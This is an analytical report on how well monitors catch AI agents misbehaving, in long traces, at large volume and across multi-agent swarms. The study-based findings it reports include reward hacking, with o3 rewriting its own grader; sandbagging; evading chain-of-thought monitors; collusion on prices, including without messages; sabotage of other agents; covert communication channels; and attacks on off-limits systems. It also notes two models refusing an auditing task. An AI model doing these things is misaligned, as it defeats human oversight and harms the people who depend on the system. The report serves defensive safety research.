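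RCTA summarises the trace in segments, uses the summaries to pick out suspicious steps, and retrieves the original text of those steps. It then checks earlier instructions to see whether an agent introduced the error or followed an order that already contained it. On software tasks with traces averaging 287 steps, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the right step in 38.3% of cases with RCTA and in 1.6% when it read the whole trace at once. Both methods used the same traces, so much of the difficulty came from how the model searched them.

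A stronger model also helped. On a subset of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found the right step 17.0% of the time when it read everything at once, compared with 7.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With RCTA the difference was much smaller, 30.0% against 27.0%.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces EMFA, a method that models how errors spread between steps. EMFA had the highest accuracy at identifying the step responsible for a failure on both parts of the Who&When benchmark. On some of the longer logs, however, EMFA and another structured method became less accurate at identifying the responsible agent, perhaps because they miss failures that don't fit the patterns they look for.

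Low accuracy on long traces may also reflect uncertainty about the right answer. When two people labelled the same run for *LongRCA Bench*, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts resolved the disagreements before anyone scored the models. Still, a failure in a long run may have several plausible origins, and a model that picks one the experts rejected gets no credit.

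### The same evidence in a longer session

In all these collections, the longer runs differ from the shorter ones in more than length. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) changed only the amount of surrounding text. In each simulated session, an agent called tools, gave a customer a personal detail halfway through as if it were the customer's own, and then kept working. The monitor had to decide whether the detail actually belonged to another customer.

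Xu first made the task impossible for a monitor that sees only one session. Xu drew the correct detail and the leaked one at random from the same small pool of plausible values, so nothing in the session could distinguish them, and a longer session could neither help nor hurt. The balanced accuracy of the seven language models used as monitors, which is the average of the share of leaks they blocked and the share of harmless sessions they approved, stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% from 2 turns to 64, where guessing would score 50%.

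Xu then gave the monitors a second run of the same request with the other customer's data changed, and a rule to block the session if the stated detail differed between the runs. (The two transcripts come from separate runs, so this isn't pooled monitoring.) The evidence was now decisive at every length, but the monitors had to find it in two transcripts. At 16 turns they averaged 86.3%.

As the sessions grew from 2 turns to 64, two of the seven monitors, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, fell from nearly perfect scores to barely above chance, losing up to 39 percentage points. The other five held steady or improved by up to 9 points. The average of all seven declined smoothly, although no individual monitor did. Short-session scores did not predict which monitors would fail.

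This is the cleanest evidence here that length alone can make a monitor fail, but the sessions were artificial and tested only one kind of leak. The monitors included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are well behind the best models of 2026. Newer models may handle far more than 64 turns, but traces can also be far longer. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run produced roughly 13 million output tokens per agent.

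Monitors can also miss misbehaviour in very short traces. In another of Xu's tests, each session was a two-line exchange, and the leaked value was plainly of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every leak, yet nine language models had an average balanced accuracy of only 60.9%. Xu then added an instruction to check whether the value was of the right type. For the seven models tested both ways, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. Researchers should therefore check that a monitor catches misbehaviour in short traces, with the same instructions, before blaming length for its failure to catch the same misbehaviour in long ones.

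This evidence doesn't support general claims that monitors can or can't handle long traces. Such claims need to specify the monitor, its instructions and the range of trace lengths, and developers need to test their own monitors on traces as long as those their agents produce. The choice of monitor could even determine whether a swarm or a single agent is easier to monitor. Splitting one long trace into many short ones might make misbehaviour much easier for Mistral-24B to find, provided that each piece still contained the evidence, but it might make no difference for one of the five monitors that held up on long traces.

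## How does monitoring difficulty grow with total compute?

Some monitoring work depends only on the amount of text, however many agents wrote it. More compute usually means more text, so this work grows with compute. A company can buy more compute for its monitor as the text grows, but it can't add people to check the alarms nearly as fast.

### False alarms and the unit of flagging

Suppose a company's agents produce 1 billion tokens of traces a day, and a monitor reads them in 20,000 pieces of 50,000 tokens each. With a false-positive rate of 1% per piece, the monitor raises about 200 false alarms a day. If two pieces contain real incidents and the detection rate is 80%, it also raises an average of 1.6 real alarms, so fewer than 1% of the alarms are real.

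More generally, let p be the share of pieces that contain misbehaviour, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is then

pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

The formula doesn't include the total amount of text, so the share of alarms that are real stays the same if the company runs ten times as many agents on the same kinds of task. But the company then has ten times as many alarms to check, about 2,000 false and 16 real, and it misses an average of 4 incidents a day instead of 0.4.

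The company could instead flag a whole trace whenever the monitor flags any piece of it. A harmless trace of 100 pieces then avoids a false alarm only if the monitor clears all 100. If the monitor's errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so it flags 63% of such traces. The true figure is probably lower because errors cluster. An unusual but permitted task may look suspicious in many pieces of the same trace. If every piece of a trace always got the same verdict, the rate would stay at 1%.

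This choice of unit can make a swarm and a single agent appear to differ when they don't. Suppose 100 agents write one piece each, a single agent writes 100 pieces, and the monitor has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each piece. The false-positive rate per trace is then 1% for the swarm and 63% for the single agent, even though the rate per run is 63% for both. Detection rates also depend on the unit. If evidence of an incident appears in three pieces and the monitor has an independent 30% chance of flagging each, it has a 66% chance of flagging at least one. Researchers should therefore score both systems per run, or per piece of equal size.

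### When the number of reviewers is fixed

If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, 200 alarms take 50 hours, a day's work for six or seven people. Ten times as much text would need more than 60 people. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical signals, and 71% of professionals in security operations centres experience burnout. Reviewing an agent's decisions may also take expertise in the agent's field. In a bank, for example, a reviewer has to tell whether an agent's judgement about a new client was defensible or discriminatory.

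With a fixed number of reviewers, the company has to lower the false-positive rate as the text grows. It can do this by raising the score at which the monitor flags a piece, but the monitor then also misses more real incidents. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might misbehave, proposes a simple model of this trade-off at low false-positive rates:

logit(D) = a + b × logit(F)

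where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), and a and b depend on the monitor and the misbehaviour. Redwood found clear evidence for the pattern in a test environment called BashArena and supporting evidence in another, LinuxArena, but the pattern doesn't hold in every setting.

The table applies the model to the company's monitor, with b set at 0.5 for illustration. The reviewers can handle 200 false alarms a day.

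| Tokens per day | False-positive rate that gives 200 false alarms | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1% | 80% |
| 10 billion | 0.1% | 56% |
| 100 billion | 0.01% | 28% |

If b were 1, the detection rate would already be 28% at 10 billion tokens. The monitor is equally good in every row, but more text forces the company to ignore more of the text that the monitor scores as suspicious. This is the clearest way that volume alone makes misbehaviour harder to catch.

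### How well monitors perform on labelled traces

To measure detection and false-positive rates, researchers need traces with known labels. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built a dataset of such traces called MALT because it had started using language models to check its evaluations for cheating and had no reliable labels to test those models against. The traces come from agents working on two METR task suites, HCAST and RE-Bench. METR focused on labelling reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Some agents misbehaved without prompting, and others because METR prompted them to. MALT also contains many runs that METR confirmed were harmless, which researchers can use to measure false-positive rates.

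In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated METR's tests a year later, keeping the prompt as close to METR's as they could. They used two of the original monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the task.

At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest monitors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every monitor caught, OpenAI's o3 changed the function that graded its work so that the work always passed, and explained this in its chain of thought. Sandbagging may be harder to catch because deliberately poor work can look like an honest failure. Most of the sandbagging examples are somewhat artificial, because researchers told the agents to sabotage a task and then edited those instructions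 out of the reasoning.

A false-positive rate of 5% would be far too high for the company in the example, which would get 1,000 false alarms a day and at most two correct ones. Hall and Thompson found that monitors raise more false alarms as they catch more of the real problems, and they don't consider the models they tested a feasible solution where missing even a few cases is unacceptable. If the company could raise its detection rate from 80% to 99% by accepting a false-positive rate of 20% instead of 5%, it would find 0.38 more incidents a day and get 3,000 more false alarms, or about 7,900 for each additional incident.

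Hall and Thompson consider the same monitors extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. If a monitor flags a share q of all traces, and its detection and false-positive rates are known, then

p = (q − F) / (D − F)

For example, if D is 80%, F is 5% and the monitor flags 12.5% of traces, about 10% of all traces contain misbehaviour. Nobody has to check which flags are correct, and the monitor doesn't have to read every trace. If D and F are exact, a random sample of 2,000 traces gives an estimate within about two percentage points of the true rate, whether the company has 20,000 traces or 20 million.

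This method works badly for rare misbehaviour. If 0.01% of traces contain misbehaviour and the company believes F is 5% when it is 5.1%, the estimate will be off by about 13 times the true share. Sampling is also a poor way to catch individual incidents. Srikumar and Nguyen suggest that companies learn from network security, where operators may log only one in 1,000 packets. At that rate, a company would miss 99.9% of incidents that each appear in a single trace, so Srikumar and Nguyen also recommend heavier monitoring where the stakes are higher.

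### Coverage, delay and monitor budgets

Developers with enough compute can have a model read everything. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's internal tool-using work, including during training and evaluation. The system alerts staff, who can stop the work. OpenAI previously monitored its employees' coding agents and many of its largest training runs. When it released Astra in September 2026, it extended similar monitoring to customers. The monitor reads the chain of thought, the actions, and the conversation's inputs and outputs, and looks for signs that an agent is exceeding its instructions, for example by moving sensitive data without permission.

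Through some interfaces, however, the monitor receives each request separately and can't join the requests into a full trace or automatically pause the conversation. The monitor also runs alongside the agent rather than approving each action in advance, so the agent can do harm before the monitor intervenes.

The effect of a delay depends on how fast the agents work. If they produce 1 billion tokens a day, a monitor that is ten minutes behind has about 7 million tokens left to read. The same delay is therefore a bigger problem with a swarm than with a single agent, even at equal total compute. If 1,000 agents do in one hour what a single agent does in 1,000 hours, a ten-minute delay covers a sixth of the swarm's run but less than 0.02% of the single agent's.

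OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the compute needed to monitor customers' use of Astra as "significant" but gives no percentage, so the claim that this monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it covers is unconfirmed. Srikumar and Nguyen report a similar figure for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which check a model's output for policy violations and used to add 23% to the compute needed to run the model. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a lightweight check on all traffic and saving the compute-heavy analysis for the small share that looks risky.

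In a two-stage system like this, the monitor budget as a share of the compute monitored is

c = a + f × b

where a is the cost of the cheap check, b is the cost of the expensive one, and f is the share of traffic that gets both. If a is 0.5%, b is 23% and f is 2%, the total is about 1%. The cost still grows in proportion to the traffic, but from a much lower starting point. The drawback is that the expensive check never sees what the cheap one misses. If the cheap check catches 90% of misbehaviour and the expensive one confirms 90% of that, the system as a whole catches 81%.

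Giving AI investigators more time can improve their results, but with diminishing returns. *How good are slop-vestigators?* tests AI models as investigators on MessageBoardAuditBench, which scores their reports. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with ten minutes, 38.8% with 30 minutes and 48.6% with two hours. Its score less than doubled with twelve times as much time, and some models, including Astra, didn't benefit in the same way. A thorough investigation can also be expensive. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of the July 2026 incident.

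The costs in the example grow at different rates:

| Task | At 1 billion tokens a day | At 10 billion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Reading every piece once | 20,000 pieces | 200,000 pieces |
| Comparing every piece with every other | 200 million pairs | 20 billion pairs |
| Checking false alarms, at a rate of 1% and 15 minutes each | 50 hours | 500 hours |
| Estimating how common misbehaviour is | 2,000 sampled traces | 2,000 sampled traces |

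A monitor given a fixed share of the agents' compute can still read everything once as total compute grows, but it eventually can't compare every pair of passages, because ten times as much text contains about a hundred times as many pairs. It then has to choose which passages to compare, and it may miss a pair that matters.

Srikumar and Nguyen also argue that a bank would find it impractical to keep and process a record of every reasoning step and tool call. Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because a billion tokens of plain English takes up only about 4 gigabytes. Processing the records costs much more than storing them, and different companies may hold parts of the records without sharing them.

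### Compute that leaves little text

All of these calculations assume that more compute produces more text for the monitor to read, but compute can grow without a proportional increase in text. Larger models do more arithmetic per token, and developers also train models to reason more briefly because every token costs money. A model can also do part of its reasoning without writing it down. If an accounting agent recognizes two invoices as duplicates without writing out a comparison, the monitor sees its conclusion but not the reasons for it.

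The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this last ability for the system card, using math competition problems that the models had to answer with no chain of thought. Astra could solve half of the problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve half of those that take a person 3.6 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra's figure may be inflated if some of the problems were in its training data. OpenAI also found that Astra could do many more tasks without a chain of thought than earlier models, though the company doesn't plan to let customers turn reasoning off completely.

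OpenAI then tested whether a monitor could tell what each model had done. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a range of tasks, and another copy of GPT-5.6 Sol, as the monitor, answered questions about their behaviour, such as whether a hint had influenced an answer or whether a program cheated on its tests. OpenAI scored the answers with g-mean², the detection rate multiplied by the share of harmless cases that the monitor clears. A monitor with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% scores 0.76, and one that flags everything scores zero.

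| What the monitor read | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, but the gap narrows as the chain of thought gets longer |
| Actions and outputs only | Consistently higher |
| Everything | Significantly lower at most output lengths, including the very longest |

For both models, longer chains of thought generally made monitoring easier. Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because its chains of thought were shorter and often left out or weakened the evidence, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. At medium reasoning effort, where Astra wrote much less than GPT-5.6 Sol, it scored lower on almost every test. Ranking the two models' difficulty by token count would therefore give the wrong order.

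Length explains only part of the gap, however. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, the gap largely closed for longer ones on three tests, including one in which the agent could cheat on impossible coding tasks. On two others, including one about destructive actions, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote more. The prompts in those tests influenced its answers, but its reasoning gave a separate justification that hid the influence. Astra's higher scores when the monitor read only actions and outputs are less encouraging than they look, because on two tests the difference came mainly from the monitor's mistakes about GPT-5.6 Sol. On two others, Astra's answers were more open about what had influenced them.

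OpenAI also ran tests in which it instructed the models to misbehave without getting caught. Astra evaded monitors that read only its chain of thought much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. A specialised monitor that read the whole trace caught almost every sabotage attempt, but sandbagging was much harder to detect. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the first layer of OpenAI's own monitoring system caught almost none of either model's sandbagging, and OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly. The detection rate was far below the roughly 80% in Hall and Thompson's tests, but their monitors specifically targeted such behaviour and had a 5% false-positive rate. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs to write out to complete a task, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks it can do without a chain of thought.

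Lower monitorability also makes it harder to measure how often a model misbehaves. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, replayed each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each complete it in a simulated workspace. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI based these judgements on the chain of thought. If Astra misbehaved as often as GPT-5.6 Sol but the monitor caught half as much of it, Astra would still get about half as many flags.

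Astra probably does misbehave less, because it also did better on tests where misbehaviour is visible in the model's actions. In one of these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol launched a substantial attack on an off-limits system in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. The number of flags still doesn't measure how large the improvement is.

Some OpenAI staff are worried about the trend. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring currently has no good substitute. OpenAI says it will not let monitorability fall below some limit unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It is also investigating whether it can reverse the decline and whether monitors could read a model's internal activity instead of its text.

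### Training a model to reveal more

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, show that training can restore some lost monitorability. Their method rewards a model for writing chains of thought that carry information about its output, the quantity I(Z;O|X) introduced earlier. For each prompt x, the model produces n pairs of a chain of thought z and an output o. The reward for pair i is

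rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ P(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output and the sum covers all n chains of thought. Suppose there are four, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2 after each of the others. The average probability is 0.35, so the expression in square brackets is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the output is equally likely after all four, the reward is zero, because none of them says anything specific about it.

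The training focuses on the least informative chains of thought. It also penalises changes in the outputs that follow a given chain of thought, which discourages the model from inventing a private code. The training uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy any particular one.

Anwar and colleagues tried the method on three models whose chains of thought had become less informative. One was GPT-OSS-120B, which they had trained to write shorter reasoning. This had reduced its monitorability score on difficult science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The method recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the savings.

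The second was a small Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide it. Training without the penalty raised the detection rate the most but caused many more false alarms.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Trained without the penalty | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Trained with the penalty | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

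At these average rates, the original model would cheat undetected in about 850 of every 1,000 runs, and the model trained with the penalty in about 170. Most of this drop came from less cheating rather than better detection. The remaining model played a customer-service agent that had learned to deny product defects. Training raised the detection rate for its false denials from 39.5% to 93.1%.

The method also improved monitoring of models that researchers had not made harder to monitor. On three safety benchmarks, two monitors became better at predicting from a partial chain of thought whether a model's response would be unsafe. But the method can produce more text. On a set of ethical questions, it roughly doubled the length of GPT-OSS-20B's chains of thought, and the passages that affected the model's answer became less frequent. The extra text may be worth reading, but it makes monitoring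 more expensive.

These were all controlled experiments on models much less capable than Astra, and in the two cases of concealment the researchers were removing a habit that earlier training had deliberately created. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains extend to problems that arise naturally in stronger agents, and whether the gains last through further training. They also did not test groups of agents.

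## Does dividing the work among agents hide misbehaviour or expose it?

Suppose an accounting department lets its agents pay any one supplier up to $10,000 a day. One agent pays a supplier $6,000 for cleaning, and another pays the same supplier $6,000 for repairs on the same day. Each payment is within the limit, but together they exceed it. A monitor that reads each agent's trace separately finds nothing wrong. A monitor that reads both traces together detects the breach, as does one that reads the trace of a single agent making both payments. The total amount of text is about the same in all three cases, so it can't explain the difference.

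### Evidence that no single trace contains

Each agent's trace often contains only part of the evidence. Suppose the two agents each pay $2,000, $4,000, $6,000 or $8,000, with equal chances and regardless of what the other pays. The total exceeds the limit in 6 of the 16 possible combinations. A per-agent monitor that flagged every run in which either agent paid $8,000 would catch 83% of the breaches and wrongly flag 20% of the permitted runs. If it also flagged payments of $6,000, it would catch every breach but wrongly flag 60% of the permitted runs. A pooled monitor can add the two payments and classify every run correctly.

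The data processing inequality, which Tran and Kiela applied to messages between agents, also applies to a monitor's separate scores. The scores can't contain more information about a breach than the traces do, and they may contain much less. In the payment example, determining whether a breach occurred takes 0.95 bits of information. The two payments together provide all 0.95 bits, but either one alone provides only 0.30.

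Summaries can preserve details that suspicion scores lose. A score of 2 out of 10 leaves out the size of the payment, but if a summary lists the amount of every payment, a simple program can add up the total for each supplier. This works well for checking limits that the department has written down, but badly for combinations that nobody has thought of, because nobody knows which facts the summaries should keep.

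Agents can cause this kind of harm without planning it. In one experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents quickly set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. A monitor that read one agent's trace might have noticed that its program contacted the system too often, but it would have had to read the other agents' traces to see why the system was failing.

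Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that agents can together have a capability that none of them has alone. In his model, a rule grants a new capability to any agent or group that has all the capabilities the rule requires. Suppose one agent can read customer records and another can send messages outside the company. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can, because they have both of the capabilities that leaking requires. The proof needs only three capabilities and one such rule.

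Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that computer security researchers have studied similar combinations of privileges for decades. He found that 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from two public collections of tool-use tasks included a step that needed several capabilities at once. This shows that the structure is common, though most of these combinations could be harmless. The theorem does not establish how hard the leak would be to detect, and a monitor that read both traces might catch it easily.

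*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) also concludes that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe together, but its main results concern a single agent. It describes an agent that runs one program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a forbidden one. To predict whether this agent is safe, a monitor would have to predict whether the first program finishes, and no algorithm can do that for every program. Limits on memory and running time make prediction possible in principle, but it can still take impractically long.

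A monitor is limited by what it can compute, even when it watches only one agent. When the work is divided among several agents, the monitor may also lack access to some of their contexts, and letting it read every context removes only that second limit. The result about prediction matters less for a monitor that reads finished traces, because those traces already show whether the program finished.

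*Multi-Agent AI Control* (Makins, Angelini and colleagues, 2026), an experimental study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that per-agent monitoring becomes less likely to catch any of the attackers as more agents coordinate. Its abstract doesn't mention matched compute. *Red-Teaming Multi-Agent Attacks for Loss-of-Control Risks* (Kitaoka, Pham and colleagues, 2026), also an experimental study, found that per-agent monitoring of a team caught far less than monitoring one agent that did the same work, and that monitoring the team as a whole closed part of the gap. It doesn't report matching compute between the team and the single agent.

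### The price of pooling

Pooling twenty traces of 50,000 tokens each produces a record of a million tokens. A monitor that performs badly on long records may lose as much from the added length as it gains from pooling. At equal compute, this doesn't put the swarm at a disadvantage, because a single agent that wrote a million tokens would leave a record just as long.

A pooled record can still be harder to interpret than a single trace of the same length. Suppose two payments together exceed a spending limit. An agent that makes both has the first in its context when it makes the second, so it may write that the total will exceed the limit. If two agents make one payment each, each may lack the other's payment in its context. The record then contains both payments, but no chain of thought mentions the breach, so the monitor has to add them up without being prompted to.

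The operator also has to decide which traces to pool. Among 1,000 agents there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Pooling only the traces of agents that used the same supplier account or changed the same file would leave far fewer combinations to check. This would catch the two payments but miss agents whose actions affect each other through a system the operator didn't think to include.

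Another approach is to give each trace its own monitor and let the monitors confer. Anthropic tested how well groups of agents combine facts through discussion, although not for monitoring. Four agents discussed two options, such as job candidates or properties, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that only individual agents knew favoured the right one.

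Groups of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Monitors that confer could fail in the same way, by agreeing that nothing is wrong because each has seen a harmless trace. A single monitor that reads the original traces avoids this risk. The result is also mildly reassuring, because agents that are bad at combining what they know may also be bad at carrying out an attack divided among them.

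### Why a swarm might be easier to catch

Dividing the work can also help a monitor. Each agent's trace is shorter, so a monitor that misses things in long traces is more likely to notice a bad step, if the step looks bad on its own. Each agent may also have a narrower job, which makes unusual actions easier to spot. If an agent's only task is to check cleaning invoices, opening the payroll file stands out, whereas a single agent that runs the whole department might open that file every day for good reasons.

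Cooperating agents often have to write to each other, and what they write can be incriminating. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a pricing game where they all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. A single company setting all the prices wouldn't have needed to write any of this down.

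But the agents also colluded after Anthropic removed every direct channel, matching each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Agents that can coordinate without words leave no written evidence of it. Here, each trace shows an agent looking up prices and setting its own, as honest competitors do. Pooling the traces would show that the prices were identical, but competition can also cause that. A monitor would have to compare the prices with the wholesale cost to tell collusion from competition.

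Agents can also expose one another. In a different experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same software and told each to translate it into a different programming language. None initially knew about the others. They assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and sabotaged each other's work. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, they left notes apologising for their malicious behaviour and asked a human to intervene. These notes could have alerted a monitor that had missed the sabotage. However, some agents disguised their malicious code as another agent's, which would mislead anyone trying to find out who was responsible.

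Numbers may help the monitor most. If it catches each of N misbehaving agents with probability q, independently of the others, it catches at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If a monitor has an independent 10% chance of catching each of 20 misbehaving agents, it has an 88% chance of catching at least one. Catching one agent may be enough to expose the whole group, because an investigator can follow its messages to the others.

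False alarms accumulate in the same way. With 20 agents, keeping the false-positive rate at 1% per run requires lowering the rate per trace from 1% to about 0.05%, and the monitor then catches fewer real cases. In Redwood Research's model of this trade-off, with b again set at 0.5, the chance of catching each agent falls from 10% to 2.4%, and the chance of catching at least one of the 20 falls from 88% to 39%. That is still almost four times the 10% chance of catching a single agent at the same false-positive rate per run.

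The calculation also assumes that every trace contains something to catch. In the payment example, q is close to zero for each agent, so adding more agents with innocent-looking traces doesn't help the monitor. The result depends on how fast q falls as the agents divide the work. Suppose a monitor would catch a single agent 60% of the time. If 20 agents do the work instead, and the monitor's chances of catching each one are independent, dividing the work exposes the misbehaviour when q is above 4.5% and hides it when q is below that. q will be well above this threshold if each agent does something plainly forbidden, but it may be well below if the swarm has split a forbidden act into ordinary steps.

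### Copies that act alike

It is doubtful that agents behave independently when they are copies of one model. In an early version of an Anthropic experiment where agents were asked to build a game, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, several agents, in several runs, gave their first story the same title. In another experiment, over half of a group that could build anything chose one of two kinds of program, and agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other.

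If every copy hides its misbehaviour in the same way and the monitor has the same blind spot each time, the monitor catches either all 20 agents or none. The chance of catching at least one is then 10%, the same as for a single agent. The table shows cases between the two extremes. It assumes that the monitor's chance of catching an agent varies from run to run according to a beta distribution, a standard way to model correlated yes-or-no outcomes.

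| Correlation between the 20 outcomes | Chance of catching at least one agent |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 88% |
| 0.1 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 45% |
| 0.7 | 21% |
| 1 (all or none) | 10% |

In every row, the monitor catches an average of two agents per run. With a higher correlation, it catches many agents in a few runs and none in most of the others. Even a correlation of 0.3 removes more than half of the advantage the monitor gained from having 20 independent chances to catch an agent.

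Nobody has reported this correlation for misbehaving agents, but some studies have measured it for wrong answers. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The errors of any two copies had an average correlation ρ of 0.70. They convert this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

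N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For ten agents, N_eff is about 1.4. As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ, or 1.43, so a thousand agents are hardly better than ten. In the experiments, N_eff stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 as the number of agents rose from 5 to 40. Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation, ρ, to preference training, in which developers train a model to give answers that people or another model prefer. This training raised ρ from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion.

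These results suggest, but only indirectly, that the lower rows of the table are plausible. The questions came from a test built around common misconceptions, which may make models fail together more than usual. Much larger models working on long tasks could also behave differently. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than its own did, because they will have different histories and not all be the same model.

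It is also hard to say how much agreement is too much. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that any measure of excess agreement between models depends on the baseline chosen for independence and on which models and questions the researchers include. Thirty human programmers asked to build the same game would also choose some of the same branch names, since "mvp" is a common abbreviation for a first working version. Anthropic's count shows that the agents acted alike, but without a human comparison it can't show how unusual that was.

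A monitor that misses one agent's bad step may still catch the same step by another agent. If it misses steps because of chance variation in its reading, 20 copies of a step give it 20 chances to catch one, but the copies add nothing if it doesn't recognise the behaviour as wrong. Similarity can also help a pooled monitor, because one agent that sends an odd request may have made a mistake, but 20 agents that send the same odd request suggest a cause worth investigating. If copies tend to misbehave together, more of them will misbehave in the runs where any do. According to Greenblatt, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face quickly joined the attack.

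A monitor that is a copy of the agents may share their blind spots. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that similar agents can be ineffective at overseeing one another. A monitor from another company should help, but perhaps less than expected. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, although some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models were wrong, those from the same company agreed more often, as did larger models.

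In the experiments by Begin and colleagues, the correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. For ten agents, using different families instead of copies raises the effective number of independent agents (N_eff) from 1.4 to 2.2. The same calculation applies to monitors, so ten monitors that make the same mistakes provide little more protection than one.

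### Messages, order and responsibility

Agents in a swarm may send each other messages through channels that the operator doesn't record, while a single agent doesn't need to message itself through other systems. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI says that in rare cases some agents learned during training to use improvised channels, even when its official collaboration tool was turned off. An agent would leave a note in a shared system, often as a reminder to itself or to test how the system worked. Other agents found the note, inferred that they were not alone, and began using the same place to collaborate.

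In OpenAI's made-up example of this, one agent writes a message inside a web address on a shared index page, giving the answer to one test question and asking for the answer to another. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, became much more common.

Messages like these may still appear in the traces, as a tool call that writes text in the sender's trace and a tool result that contains the same text in the recipient's. But nothing labels the text as a message, so a per-agent monitor may see only a strange web address. A pooled monitor can connect the two traces if it detects the matching text. If the recipient belongs to another company, the operator has only the sender's trace.

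Even official messages between agents may become shorter and harder for people to understand. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson points out that training agents to work together under limits on tokens and turns rewards them for communicating efficiently. Anderson presents the loss of readability as a risk and reports no measurements of it.

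The order of events can also be uncertain. A single trace lists an agent's steps in sequence, but two traces of ten steps each can be combined in 184,756 ways, even if the order within each is known. Accurate clocks remove most of the uncertainty, and messages remove some of it, because no agent can read a note before another has written it. In the July incident, the investigators had to reconstruct the timestamps, which Greenblatt notes may contain small errors.

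In the payment example, the order of events doesn't affect whether the agents broke the limit, but it matters a great deal when assigning blame. Suppose the second agent checked how much the department had paid the supplier that day. It made an honest mistake if it checked before the first payment went through, but if it checked afterwards, it saw the $6,000 and ignored the limit. A clock error of a few seconds could lead an investigator to blame the wrong agent, or to blame an agent for a fault in the payment system.

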